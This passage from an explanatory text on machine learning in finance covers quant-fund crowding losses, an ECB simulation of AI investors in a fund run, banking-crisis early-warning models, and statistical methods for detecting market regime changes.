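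Several details point to forced selling. The S&P 500 rose on the first two days, so bad news about the economy can't explain the losses. The strategy lost most in medium-sized stocks, where funds of this kind had most reason to trade. When Khandani and Lo ran it on the smallest tenth of companies, whose shares are too hard to trade in bulk, it made money on all three days. If the patterns behind the strategies had stopped working, the sharp rebound in prices on Friday would be hard to explain.

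None of this identifies the first seller or its motive. Khandani and Lo favour the explanation that a large firm with losses on mortgage investments sold its stocks because they were the easiest assets to turn into cash. They accept that several funds may instead have chosen to reduce risk, without realising how many others held the same positions. Their simulation also ignores trading costs and uses only past prices, whereas real funds used many other inputs.

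In a follow-up under the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) simulated portfolios built on common stock-picking factors and examined records of individual transactions. They concluded that funds had been cutting their positions throughout July. The simulations pointed to a short burst of selling on the morning of 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August, a day before the large losses began. From 8 August, firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell also withdrew capital, which would have made each sale move prices further. Khandani and Lo still call these findings conjectures.

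The funds had become more fragile while their recorded risk looked acceptable. The simulated strategy earned an average of 0.57% a day in 1998 but only 0.15% in 2006, as more money went into such trades. A fund using the ordinary leverage of 2 to 1 in 1998 would have needed almost 8 to 1 in 2006 to earn the same return. Khandani and Lo used this calculation to set the leverage in their simulation because they couldn't observe what real funds used. They add that strategies of this type dampen price swings by buying what others are selling. As more money follows these strategies, measured volatility falls, which seems to justify more leverage.

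A value-at-risk model estimated on those calm years would have made this mistake, because the past returns it used, though accurately recorded, came from a market in which similar funds had not yet all tried to sell at once.

None of these calculations requires machine learning, and the simulated strategy is a fixed formula. A fund that uses machine learning faces the same danger if its positions overlap with those of leveraged rivals. Its model can also make matters worse by selling when prices fall. A model that bets on reversals would buy instead, if the fund's lender allowed it.

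### Losses in 2024 and 2026

Chinese quantitative funds went through a similar episode in early February 2024. Many were more heavily invested in small companies than their benchmark indices were, and some had added leverage. Small-company shares fell steeply while state-backed investors bought funds that tracked large-company indices, which supported the shares that the quantitative funds held too little of. On 6 February the state investor Central Huijin announced that it would widen its purchases, and smaller companies' shares then recovered.

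The authorities also restricted short selling, which many market-neutral strategies rely on. Later that month, the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges suspended the quantitative fund manager Lingjun from trading for three days, after it sold about 2.57 billion yuan of shares within a minute on 19 February. A model trained on earlier Chinese data could have learned that small companies tended to outperform, but not which shares the state would buy or which trades it would restrict.

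The losses of March 2026 are harder to attribute to crowding than those of August 2007, when market-neutral funds lost money while the wider market was calm. In March 2026 stocks and bonds fell together, and the war and the rise in oil prices were enough to hurt funds that had no positions in common.

At least one link in the chain was visible in July 2026, when margin calls forced Situational Awareness to sell to Citadel at a 10% discount. If a fund with a leverage of 3 sold its whole portfolio at that discount, it would lose 30% of its capital. But a sale to a single buyer doesn't necessarily push down market prices as a rush of orders would, so the discount doesn't measure the harm to other funds.

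Press reports of such losses usually don't establish whether a fund used machine learning, because "quantitative" can mean anything from a fixed formula to a neural network and funds rarely disclose their methods. The reports also usually leave unclear whether crowding or a changed pattern of returns caused the losses. If crowding was the cause, losses should be largest in the assets that similar funds hold in common, and prices should recover at least partly when the selling stops. If the pattern had changed, a model would keep losing money after the forced sales ended. Investigators can't distinguish these explanations using monthly returns alone, so they need at least daily returns, and preferably the funds' positions and trades.

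### Two kinds of AI in a simulated fund run

Simulations let researchers see every decision, which no study of real funds has managed. In *Ex Machina*, a paper the European Central Bank (ECB) published in May 2026, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues took a standard model of a run on a mutual fund and replaced its human investors with AI. One group used Q-learning, which learns the value of each action by trial and error. The other consisted of copies of a large language model, DeepSeek's R1-0528.

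The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose to redeem (take their money out) or stay. Anyone who redeems gets $1 at once. The fund has to sell $1.25 of assets to raise each dollar, so every redemption costs those who stay. Their later payoff also depends on θ, the strength of the economy, which ranges from 0.4 to 1 in the experiment. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays gets

2θ × (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W).

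When θ is 0.6, an investor who stays gets $1.20 if nobody redeems, exactly $1 if 20 investors do, and about $0.79 if all 29 other active investors do. Investors do better by redeeming whenever θ is below 0.5 and by staying whenever it is above about 0.77. Between those values, the better choice depends on what the others do, so either a full run or no run can be rational.

A Q-learning investor keeps a score for each action at each level of θ. After every round it moves the score of the action it took a tenth of the way towards the payoff it received:

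new score = 0.9 × old score + 0.1 × payoff.

Each investor usually takes the action with the higher score but sometimes picks at random to explore, and does so less often over the 500,000 rounds. In the basic game, all 30 investors learned to redeem when θ was below about 0.56 and to stay when it was above. This is the best policy for an investor who expects each of the others to redeem or stay with equal probability.

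Anand and colleagues then added the risk of default by making the return on the fund's assets 2 with probability θ and zero otherwise, instead of always 2θ. The average return is the same, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave as before. But the Q-learning investors redeemed far more often, even when staying was the better choice whatever the others did. They switched to staying only when θ reached about 0.85.

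The updating rule shows why. Suppose θ is 0.8 and everyone stays, so that staying pays $2 four times out of five and nothing otherwise, or $1.60 on average. An investor starts with the correct scores, 1.60 for staying and 1.00 for redeeming. Five defaults in a row cut the score for staying to 1.44, 1.30, 1.17, 1.05 and then 0.94, at which point redeeming looks better. The chance of five straight defaults is 1 in 3,125, but training lasts thousands of rounds at each level of θ, so such a run is almost certain to happen.

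From then on the investor redeems and always gets its $1. It learns what staying pays only when a random choice makes it stay, which happens less and less often, so its low score for staying is rarely corrected. Its redemptions also reduce the payoff for investors who still stay, which lowers their scores too. Psychologists and economists call this bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark about a cat that sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too.

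Further experiments support this explanation. Anand and colleagues raised the payoff in a default from 0 to 0.75 and lowered the payoff in good times to keep the average unchanged. The point at which investors began to stay fell by about 0.20, to below 0.77. Since the average return was the same, the size of the rare loss had driven the excess redemptions. A lower learning rate, which gives each new payoff less weight, delayed the switch to redeeming. At θ = 0.8, investors first learned to stay, then all but the slowest learners drifted back towards redeeming.

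The language models behaved differently. Each investor was a separate call to the same model with the same description of the game. Default risk barely affected their choices, because they calculated the average payoff and compared it with $1. But when θ was between 0.5 and 0.77, they failed to coordinate. Some stayed because they expected the rest to stay. Others redeemed, either because they assumed the rest were equally likely to stay or redeem, or because they planned for the worst case. This caused a partial run whose size was hard to predict.

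The investors chose more consistently when each received a slightly different private estimate of θ instead of the true value. All of them then reasoned that the others would redeem below some threshold, and they redeemed about as often as theory predicts. With θ at 0.55, 14 stayed and 16 redeemed, depending on the estimate each had received.

The language models' training data may partly explain that last result. Their written reasoning often identified the problem as a "global game", the economists' name for this kind of model, and the published solution was probably in the data. Anand and colleagues did try other descriptions of the game, including one with no mention of finance, and the models still failed to coordinate. But they tried these only in the basic version, without private estimates, so familiarity with the published solution could still explain the results with private estimates,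 where the models did best. The description without finance also led to fewer redemptions, so wording alone can change the size of a run.

The Q-learning result depends on the assumption that investors who redeem never see what they would have earned by staying. Real traders can often get this information. A fund that sells a stock can look up its later price and use it to correct its model. It can't as easily tell what the price would have been had it not sold, which matters when its trades are large. Many trading systems also learn from stored data that they can revisit, instead of forgetting old payoffs at a fixed rate.

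The experiment has no market prices and no lenders, and each trial uses only one kind of AI. It can't be used to estimate how likely a run is in a real market, where people, fixed formulas and several kinds of model trade together. But it shows that investors can withdraw at the same time because they share a learning rule, even without leverage and when each has a good reason to stay. Anand and colleagues want supervisors to collect data on the types of AI that funds use, and they favour safeguards, such as trading halts, that work whatever the type.

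### Can past crises prepare a model for the next one?

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, doubt that a model can learn how to handle a crisis from earlier ones, because crises are rare and differ in their details. How a crisis unfolds also depends on how banks, funds and authorities react to it and to each other. Those reactions appear in no dataset until the situation arises, and the players themselves may not know in advance what they will do.

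To study how AI adds to the problem, Danielsson and Uthemann use a model of the same family as the fund-run game, in which each investor's best choice depends on what the others do. If AI systems process information better than people, rely on the same data and act faster, the market can move more abruptly from stability to crisis. A price fall that once took days, giving a central bank time to respond, might then take minutes. The working-paper version, Danielsson (2024), proposes that authorities build their own AI systems, connect them directly to private firms' systems and set up crisis facilities that act automatically.

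This argument is theoretical, and the ECB experiment supports only part of it. The Q-learning investors did switch abruptly and together, but the language models disagreed when θ was in the middle range, even though they had the same data, design and instructions. Similar models therefore need not act alike, at least when the problem allows several answers.

The opposing view is that crises resemble each other enough to learn from. Even Danielsson and Uthemann accept that three weaknesses recur: too much leverage, a rush into safe and liquid assets when firms fear for their survival, and a system so opaque that firms stop trusting each other. Khandani and Lo compare August 2007 with the US stock market crash of 1987 and the bond-market losses of 1998, and suggest the pattern may be age-old. Early-warning models rely on the same idea when they treat rapid credit growth as a sign of danger.

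Khandani and Lo simulated the same market-neutral stock strategy in 1998 and 2007. In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its government bonds, and leveraged bond funds had to sell at a loss to meet margin calls. The mechanism was much like that of 2007, yet the simulated strategy lost more than 1% on only one day in August and September 1998. A model trained on that episode would have predicted that a credit crisis hardly affects market-neutral stock trading. That prediction would have been badly wrong in 2007, because by then more money followed such strategies, leverage was probably higher, and more firms traded both credit and stocks.

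So Danielsson and Uthemann are right about the kind of lesson most trading models learn, which is how particular prices moved after particular signals. Forced selling did recur, but past prices alone would not have shown where it would happen next. A model would have needed data on who held which assets and with how much borrowed money, which outsiders seldom have.

Khandani and Lo used returns to estimate indirectly how hard a fund's assets are to sell. In a market that is easy to trade in, this month's return should barely help predict next month's, since traders would exploit any pattern. A persistent correlation between successive returns therefore suggests that the assets are hard to sell. By this measure, equity hedge funds had been getting less liquid since 2000, apart from a brief break in 2004. Khandani and Lo also applied the measure to daily data on a natural-gas trade that reportedly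 helped to bring down the hedge fund Amaranth in September 2006. The measure passed its statistical threshold in April 2006, but it had almost done so a year before the collapse, so it was a better guide to vulnerability than to timing. They also chose this example knowing that the fund had collapsed.

Traders also learn from crises, which makes the next one harder to predict. In November 2007, Khandani and Lo expected any further forced sale to do less harm to stock funds in the near future, because everyone now knew how crowded the funds' strategies were. If funds respond to a crisis by reducing the positions that caused it, a model trained on that crisis will be tuned to detect a risk that has since shrunk.

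## Forecasting a crisis months ahead

Some weaknesses, above all too much borrowing, recur from one crisis to the next. Early-warning models use them to estimate the chance that a crisis will begin within the next year or two. Central banks consult these estimates when they decide whether banks should hold more capital. The estimates could also help someone who runs a lending or trading model forecast the crisis share in use, the part of the error-gap identity that the model's builder can't control.

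### How an early-warning model is built

In most designs, each row of data describes one country in one period. *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction* (Bluwstein, Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) started from 2,499 country-years, covering 17 advanced economies between 1870 and 2016. Its database marks 90 of these as crises, meaning that the country had bank runs, or sharp rises in defaults with heavy capital losses that ended in public intervention, bankruptcy or forced mergers.

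The model has to recognise an approaching crisis, so the label marks the one or two years before the crisis begins. Bluwstein and colleagues dropped the crisis year and the four years after it, because a recovering economy is neither calm nor heading for a new crisis. They also dropped the world wars, the later years of the Great Depression and any row with missing data. That left 1,249 rows, including 95 with the pre-crisis label, which came from the years before only 49 crises.

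Ten of the model's twelve inputs describe the country itself, including the two-year change in private credit relative to GDP and the slope of the yield curve (the long-term interest rate minus the short-term rate). The two-year change in credit averaged 6.6% of GDP in the years before crises and 2.1% in other years. The slope averaged −0.34 percentage points before crises and +0.85 otherwise, so short-term rates were often above long-term ones before a crisis.

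The other two inputs are the average credit growth and average slope in all the other countries. The averages leave out the country itself because, if every row for 2007 contained the same global average, a flexible model could use that number to identify the year and then learn that most countries were about to have a crisis. Bluwstein and colleagues shuffled global averages between years, which removed their economic meaning. A model with one shuffled average as its only input still reached an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

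The model outputs a probability, and its user has to choose the threshold above which that probability counts as an alarm. Suppose a missed crisis does M times as much harm as a false alarm. Acting on a probability p is worthwhile if p × M is greater than 1 − p, so the threshold should be 1 / (1 + M). Bluwstein and colleagues chose the threshold that caught 80% of pre-crisis years, which was 9.6%. If the probabilities are accurate, this threshold implies that a missed pre-crisis year is about nine times as harmful as a false alarm.

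Beutel, List and von Schweinitz (2018), in *An evaluation of early warning models for systemic banking crises*, chose their threshold to maximise relative usefulness. When the two kinds of error have equal weight, this measure is the share of pre-crisis periods caught minus the share of other periods wrongly flagged, so a model that always or never raises an alarm scores zero. Because the equal weights apply to shares, and the data contained 1,608 ordinary quarters but only 171 pre-crisis ones, missing one pre-crisis quarter counted as much as 9.4 false alarms. The two studies therefore made almost the same trade-off.

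### Flexible models on 147 years of data

Bluwstein and colleagues compared logistic regression with five machine learning methods. The most accurate was extremely randomised trees, a variant of the random forest in which each tree chooses among randomly placed splits instead of searching for the best ones. They tested the models mainly by cross-validation. They divided the rows of data at random into five groups, but kept the two years before each crisis in the same group. They then trained the models on four groups and tested them on the fifth, repeating this until every group had been the test set.

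In cross-validation, a model can be trained on data from 2008 and then tested on 1990. Bluwstein and colleagues therefore also ran a forecasting test for each year from 1946, with training data that ended two years earlier. The table shows the AUC for both tests.

| Model | Cross-validation, 1870–2016 | Forecasts, 1946–2016 | Forecasts, 1946–2003 | Forecasts, 2004–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely randomised trees | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
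| Random forest | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Support vector machine | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Single decision tree | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.87 |

In cross-validation, the gain from machine learning looks large enough to matter. With thresholds set to catch 80% of pre-crisis years, the extremely randomised trees wrongly flagged 18% of the other years, while logistic regression wrongly flagged 31%. In the forecasting test, the machine learning methods mostly still performed better, but none of the differences between models was statistically significant. Bluwstein and colleagues prefer cross-validation because there are too few crises for a forecasting test to separate the models. Their point about statistical power is fair, but the forecasting test is closer to how such a model would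 be used.

The AUC also depends heavily on how the rows are grouped. When Bluwstein and colleagues assigned rows to groups with no restriction, the extremely randomised trees had an AUC of 0.91. When they put all rows from the same year in one group, and also kept the two years before each crisis together, it fell to 0.77. Most of the drop came from the global financial crisis, which began in 2008 in 15 of the 17 countries. If those rows are all in the test group, the training data contain no similar crisis. The trees' AUC was still at least 0.04 higher than that of logistic regression.

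The trees missed six of the 49 crises completely, partly because they relied on national averages. Britain's Barings crisis of 1890 came from concentrated lending to Argentina, which hardly shows up in total British credit. Spain's crisis of 1977 followed the end of the Franco regime and the liberalisation of its banks, a rule change not included in the inputs.

### Credit growth and the yield curve

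To find out what drove the forecasts, Bluwstein and colleagues used Shapley values, which divide a prediction among its inputs. The method comes from game theory, where it splits a payoff among players who earned it together. It adds inputs to the model one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the prediction.

Suppose a model predicts a 5% chance of a crisis with no information about a country, 9% given only that credit growth is high, 8% given only that the yield curve is inverted, and 20% given both. Credit growth adds 4 percentage points if it enters first and 12 if it enters second, so its Shapley value is the average, 8 points. The yield curve adds 3 or 11, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the whole rise from 5% to 20%.

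On average across all rows, the slope of the global yield curve accounted for 23% of the attributions in the extremely randomised trees, global credit growth for 18%, and the domestic slope and domestic credit growth for 11% each. Global credit growth made little difference at low or medium levels, but the estimated risk climbed steeply once growth was well above about 3% a year. Fast domestic credit growth combined with a flat or inverted global yield curve raised the estimated risk by more than their separate effects would suggest. A logistic regression can represent such patterns only if its builder adds them by hand.

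Shapley values describe how a model uses its inputs, and an input can affect the model's predictions without causing crises. The yield curve is a well-known predictor of recessions, so it might predict crises only because the two often occur together. Bluwstein and colleagues tested this by looking separately at crises without a recession. The slope of the domestic yield curve still helped to predict them, but the global slope did not.

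The importance of the inputs also changed over time. Global credit growth was by far the most important input, but only during the global financial crisis. Germany and Switzerland had crises even though their own credit had been shrinking relative to GDP, because their banks were exposed to other countries. Distribution shift therefore affects early-warning models too, as a model trained on earlier crises would probably have given global credit much less weight.

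### Why another study favoured logistic regression

Beutel and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about machine learning. They used quarterly data on 15 advanced economies from 1970 to 2016, a sample with 22 banking crises, and had each model predict whether a crisis would begin in 5 to 12 quarters. They tested the models on the period from the third quarter of 2005 to the end of 2016, re-estimating each one every quarter on the data available by then. The table gives each model's relative usefulness with all ten inputs.

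| Model | Fitted to the full sample | Forecasts, 2005–2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Single decision tree | 0.67 | 0.13 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.96 | −0.06 |
| Random forest | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Support vector machine | 0.93 | −0.19 |

The random forest fitted the past almost perfectly but was useless for forecasting. Beutel and colleagues attribute this to overfitting and use a thought experiment to show why the near-perfect fit should have been a warning. Suppose the true chance of a crisis is 80% in half of all quarters and 20% in the rest. A forecaster who knew these chances and raised an alarm whenever they exceeded 50% would catch 80% of crises and wrongly flag 20% of quarters without a crisis, for a usefulness of 0.6. A model that scores close to 1 on past data has therefore memorised events that nobody could have predicted.

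The two studies disagree partly because they tested the models differently. Bluwstein and colleagues found the clearest lead for machine learning in cross-validation, which Beutel and colleagues avoided for comparing models because it tends to overstate how well flexible models perform. In the forecasting test of Bluwstein and colleagues, the lead over logistic regression was too small to distinguish from chance, and for 2004 to 2016 it almost disappeared for the tree-based methods.

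Test design can't explain everything, because the random forest still forecast well in one study and failed in the other. The inputs probably matter too. Beutel and colleagues included house prices, the exchange rate and the oil price, but not the slope of the yield curve or credit growth abroad, which were the most important inputs in the longer dataset. Their data also began a century later, so the models had been trained on far fewer crises when the test started. Quarterly data make this worse for a flexible model, because neighbouring quarters before the same crisis are similar and easy to memorise.

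The method of setting the threshold is a less likely cause, because with all ten inputs logistic regression also had the best AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. The method could still matter because a model that overfits gives extreme probabilities on its training data, so a threshold chosen there may be wrong for new data.

These explanations remain partly guesswork, because neither study changed one element at a time to find what reversed the result. Outsiders can't easily do this either, because some of the data are proprietary, though Beutel and colleagues published their code in 2019. Their test also depends heavily on one event, the crisis of 2007 and 2008. Logistic regression did better in the test than on the full sample, which suggests that this crisis suited it unusually well.

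An earlier study by Holopainen and Sarlin (2017) did find that machine learning performed better in a forecasting test. Beutel and colleagues suspect that the sample explains this result, because more than 95% of its pre-crisis periods fell within the test period, leaving the first models almost no crises to learn from. For now, logistic regression with credit and yield-curve inputs is a sensible starting point, and more flexible models should have to beat it in a forecasting test before anyone relies on them.

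A forecaster can also combine several models instead of choosing one. Fouliard, Howell and Rey did this in *Answering the Queen* (2019), using models that included regressions and decision trees to forecast crises in seven countries between 1985 and 2018. They used online learning, which updates the forecast as each new outcome arrives. A common version takes a weighted average of the models' forecasts, then shifts weight towards the models that did best.

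Suppose two models with equal weights give a 60% and a 10% chance of a crisis, so the combined forecast is 35%. If a crisis follows, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.81. A typical rule multiplies each weight by e^(−2 × squared error), then rescales the weights to add up to one. The first model's weight rises to 79%, and the same two forecasts would now combine to 49%.

Online learning is limited in early warning because it must wait for outcomes. A forecast of whether a crisis will begin in 5 to 12 quarters may take three years to check. In the test by Beutel and colleagues, a forecast made in early 2006 could generally use labels only up to early 2003. Online learning can therefore correct a model that has been wrong for several years, but it can't react to a boom that began last year.

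### What an alarm can justify

Crises are rare, so even a fairly accurate model gives mostly false alarms. Suppose 4% of years precede a crisis, and a model catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 20% of the others. Over 1,000 years, the model catches 32 of the 40 pre-crisis years and wrongly flags 192 of the other 960. Only 32 of its 224 alarms, or one in seven, are correct.

The alarm is still informative, because the chance of a crisis is about 14% after an alarm, compared with 4% overall and 1% after a year without one. But for half the alarms to be right, a model that catches 80% of pre-crisis years could flag no more than 3.3% of ordinary years. No model in either study came close to that in a forecasting test.

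The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common pre-crisis years are. Bluwstein and colleagues counted up to two years before each crisis as pre-crisis, and these years made up 7.6% of their sample. At that rate, 27% of the alarms from the extremely randomised trees would be correct, compared with 18% for logistic regression.

Bluwstein and colleagues add that some false alarms came more than two years before a real crisis, and others came while neighbouring countries were in trouble. Such alarms may be useful even though they are scored as errors. The researchers also suggest that policy may have prevented some of the crises the model predicted. That is possible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any false alarm, and the data can't show how often it is true.

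If one alarm in seven is right, a precaution is worth taking only if its benefit in a crisis is more than seven times its cost. Cheap steps that are easy to reverse can pass this test. A bank might run its models on crisis scenarios, check that its fallback works, or stop adding to its riskiest loans. A regulator might ask banks to build up extra capital gradually. Selling a whole portfolio or switching off a lending model would usually fail, because the cost arises at every alarm and the benefit at only one in seven.

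An alarm can also change which of the two models from the error-gap example is the better choice. The original model is wrong 10% of the time in calm periods and 40% in crises, while the refitted model is wrong 13% and 30% of the time, so the refitted model is better only when crises make up more than about 23% of the period. Suppose crises make up 30% of the coming period if the alarm is right and 5% if it is wrong. After an alarm, the expected crisis share is 8.6%, so in this case the original model is still the better choice.

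That comparison treats all errors as equally costly. If an error in a crisis costs more than 3.2 times as much as one in a calm period, the refitted model is better after an alarm. If it costs more than 5.4 times as much, the refitted model is better even without an alarm. So the alarm changes the decision only when the ratio is between 3.2 and 5.4. A firm can work out its own range before it spends money on an early-warning model.

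### Forecasting the crisis share in stock markets

A trading model needs a forecast of market conditions, which can turn bad without a banking crisis. In a June 2026 preprint, Poudel, an independent researcher, tested whether past prices could provide such a forecast, using daily prices of ten stock indices from 2000 to 2025. In each of 84 windows, Poudel trained five types of model on eight years of data to predict whether the index would rise or fall the next day, then tested them on the following two years.

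Poudel labelled the regimes by fitting a statistical model with two hidden states to each index's returns and recent volatility, and calling the more volatile state a crisis. A different labelling method could give different crisis shares. The crises in this test are periods of high volatility, which need not involve failing banks or forced sales.

For each window, Poudel calculated a penalty meant to indicate how far the model's error in use would differ from its error in training. The penalty is the change in the crisis share between training and use, multiplied by a measure of how easily a classifier can tell crisis days from calm ones. When Poudel used the crisis share that actually occurred in the two test years, the penalty's rank correlation with the size of the error gap was 0.729 (1 would mean identical rankings of the windows). The correlation was positive for all ten indices.

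This figure uses information that nobody has in advance, and part of it follows from the definitions. By the error-gap identity, the error gap is the change in the crisis share multiplied by another factor, and so is the penalty. The penalty's other factor averaged 0.93 and barely varied, so the penalty is almost a restatement of the change in the crisis share. The result shows that changes in the crisis share explain much of the difference in error gaps between windows, but not that anyone could have predicted those gaps. The 84 windows also cover at most nine test periods, and stock markets tend to fall together, so they provide less evidence than 84 independent windows would.

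When Poudel calculated the penalty from training data alone, the correlation fell to 0.084, statistically indistinguishable from zero. The classifier could still separate calm days from crisis days very well, but it gave no indication of how many crisis days the next two years would bring.

This failure is less conclusive than it looks, because the training-only penalty used the estimated chance of moving from calm to crisis on a single day in place of the share of future days spent in crisis. If the daily chance of entering a crisis is 0.1% and that of leaving one is 1%, a market that is calm today should spend about 7.5% of the next two years in crisis, but the penalty would use 0.1%. A fairer test would use this longer-range forecast, or one that also includes credit growth and the yield curve. Even the longer-range forecast assumes that the switching probabilities stay constant, and eight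 years of prices may contain only one or two crises to estimate them from.

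## Recognising a change of regime as it happens

A firm that can't forecast the next crisis may still recognise it soon after it starts. Regime detection estimates the current regime from the data available today. It gives no advance warning, and it helps only if a crisis lasts much longer than the time needed to detect it. The methods in this section monitor the market, whereas a drift monitor tracks the inputs and errors of one model.

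### The hidden Markov filter

The best-known method treats the regime as a hidden variable that switches at random. *Regime-Switching Models* (Hamilton, 2005) describes the standard version, a hidden Markov model. Tomorrow's regime depends only on today's, and each regime has its own distribution of returns. A model with two regimes has one daily probability of entering a crisis and another of leaving it. Its input is usually just the series of returns.

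Each day the filter first makes a prediction:

predicted chance of crisis = yesterday's estimate × chance of staying in crisis + (1 − yesterday's estimate) × chance of entering one.

It then updates the prediction with today's return. If L is the likelihood of that return in a crisis divided by its likelihood in calm, then

new estimate = predicted chance × L / (predicted chance × L + 1 − predicted chance).

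Suppose the daily chances of entering and leaving a crisis are again 0.1% and 1%, and yesterday's estimated chance of being in a crisis was 0.9%. The predicted chance for today is 0.99 × 0.9% + 0.1% × 99.1%, or about 1%. Suppose also that returns are normally distributed with a mean of zero, and that daily volatility is 1% in calm and 3% in a crisis. For a return of x%, L is then ⅓ × e^(4x²/9).

If the market falls by 2%, L is 1.97 and the estimate rises from 1% to only about 2%. If it falls by 4%, L is about 408 and the estimate jumps to about 80%. A 4% fall is four standard deviations in a calm market, where it almost never happens, but only 1.3 in a crisis.

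The filter therefore detects a violent crisis at once, but a slow one late or not at all. If the market fell by 2% every day, the estimate would take seven days to pass 50%, and by then investors would have lost 13%. Daily falls of 1.5% would never push it past 50%, because any move smaller than about 1.57% is more likely in calm than in a crisis. After 20 such days the market would be down 26%, with the estimate still below 1%. Even if the crisis regime were given an average return of −0.2% a day, equivalent to losing 40% in a year, the estimate would stay below 2%.

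In this example, the filter also reacts to a 4% rise exactly as it does to a 4% fall. It assumes that returns in each regime follow a normal distribution, but real markets have extreme days even in calm periods, so a single outlier can set off a false alarm. Hamilton notes that the method also works with other distributions, including ones in which extreme days are more common.

### Detection delay against false alarms

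The transition probabilities determine how much evidence the filter needs to recognise a change of regime. When yesterday's estimated chance of a crisis was close to zero, today's predicted chance is roughly the daily chance of entering one. The table shows how this daily chance of entry affects an alarm that sounds when the estimate passes 50%, if each day is judged on its own.

| Daily chance of entering a crisis | One-day move that sets off the alarm | Average time between false alarms in calm | Average wait for an alarm in a crisis |
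|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.2% | 181 years | 6.4 days |
| 1% | 3.6% | 11.5 years | 4.3 days |
| 5% | 3.0% | 1.5 years | 3.2 days |

Halving the wait, from 6.4 to 3.2 days, makes false alarms more than a hundred times as frequent. The actual filter adds up evidence over several days, so true and false alarms both come somewhat sooner than in the table. With real returns, false alarms would be much more frequent in every row.

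Changing the alarm threshold has the same effect as changing the entry probability. With an entry probability of 0.1%, lowering the threshold from 50% to 9% gives the same alarms as the second row. As with early-warning models, the right threshold depends on how much worse a missed crisis is than a false alarm.

The data give only a rough estimate of the probability of entering a crisis. With six crises on record, the estimate has a standard error of about 40% of its value. Hamilton points out that series often contain few switches between regimes, which is one reason most applications keep the transition probabilities constant and use only two or three regimes.

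### Tracking the time since the last break

Unlike a hidden Markov model, Bayesian online change-point detection doesn't assume that a new crisis will resemble the old ones. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, divide the data into runs, each with parameters independent of those of earlier runs. Every day the method calculates a probability for each possible length of the current run, which is the time since the last break.

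If breaks come every λ days on average, each run length r has two possible continuations:

- the run goes on: weight of r + 1 = probability of r × fit × (1 − 1/λ)
- the run ends: weight of 0 = sum over all r of probability of r × fit × 1/λ

"Fit" is the likelihood of today's return given the data in a run of length r. Dividing all the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities.

Adams and MacKay applied the method to daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975, with λ set to 250 days, or about one trading year. Suppose that, with their settings, a long run has had a daily volatility of 1%. The chance that a new run began yesterday starts at 1/250, or 0.4%. A fall of 2% today raises it to only 0.5%, while a fall of 4% raises it to about 28%. Adams and MacKay marked the 1973 oil embargo and two events of the Watergate affair on their charts, but they didn't count detections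 or false alarms, so their example illustrates the method without measuring its reliability.

Under these formulas, the chance that a run ends today is always exactly 1/λ, whatever today's return, because every run passes on the same fraction of its weight. An alarm based on that number would therefore never sound. A useful alarm has to use the total probability of short runs, such as those under ten days, which rises only after data from the new run have arrived.

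The method can detect a crisis unlike any before it, but it keeps no record of what earlier crises looked like. It treats a sudden return to calm as a break, just as it does a crash, so the user still has to check whether volatility has risen or fallen. Because the model holds its parameters constant between breaks, it fits a gradually deteriorating market poorly.

### Penalising every switch

Statistical jump models deal with a practical problem, which is that a signal that changes every few weeks is expensive to trade on. Shu, Yu and Mulvey (2024), in *Downside Risk Reduction Using Regime-Switching Signals*, describe each day by a few features and each regime by a typical value of those features, called its centre. The model chooses the centres and the sequence of regimes that minimise

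sum over all days of ½ × (squared distance from the day's features to its regime's centre) + λ × number of switches.

Here λ is the jump penalty. When λ is zero, the model assigns each day to the nearest centre and ignores the order of the days. If λ is high enough, the model puts the whole history in one regime.

Shu and colleagues used three features, all calculated from returns. One is downside deviation, a version of volatility that counts only losses. The other two divide average return by downside deviation, over two longer horizons. Because these ratios reflect average return as well as risk, the model can distinguish a volatile rise from a volatile fall.

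Each evening, the model finds the sequence of regimes for the past 3,000 days that minimises the sum of the distance terms and switching penalties, and reports the regime of the last day. Suppose λ is 50 and, once the market deteriorates, labelling a day "crisis" lowers its distance term by 4. The model will switch after 13 days, when the total reduction of 52 exceeds the penalty. If the reduction were 20 a day, it would switch after three days. The features are averages over past weeks, which adds to the delay.

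On the S&P 500 from 1982 to 2023, the model changed regime 9.7 times a year without a penalty, 2.7 times with a penalty of 5, and 0.8 times with a penalty of 35. A hidden Markov model changed regime 8.5 times a year. Averaging its output over 20 days still left two changes a year, and the averaging alone delays a signal by at least ten days.

In the pandemic crash of 2020, a jump model with a penalty of 50 recognised both the start and the end about half a month late. An investor who followed it would have avoided a drawdown of about 20% but missed much of the rebound, so the signal didn't necessarily raise returns. Shu and colleagues describe the delay as typical. A jump model is therefore of little use in a crisis that lasts only days, such as the one that hit quantitative equity funds in August 2007.

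### Measuring how unusual a day is

The turbulence index doesn't estimate a regime at all. It measures how unusual today's returns are across a set of assets, given their history. Kritzman and Li (2010), in *Skulls, Financial Turbulence, and Risk Management*, based it on a statistic from 1927, the Mahalanobis distance, which was first used to compare human skulls. If y is the list of today's returns, μ their historical averages and Σ their historical covariance matrix (which holds all the volatilities and correlations), then

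turbulence = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ).

With two assets, the formula becomes (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²), where a and b are today's returns in standard deviations from their averages and ρ is the historical correlation. Suppose stocks and bonds have had a correlation of −0.3. On a day when stocks fall by two standard deviations and bonds rise by two, turbulence is 6.2. If both fall by two, it is 11.4. If returns were normally distributed, turbulence would reach 6.2 about one day in 22 and 11.4 about one day in 300.

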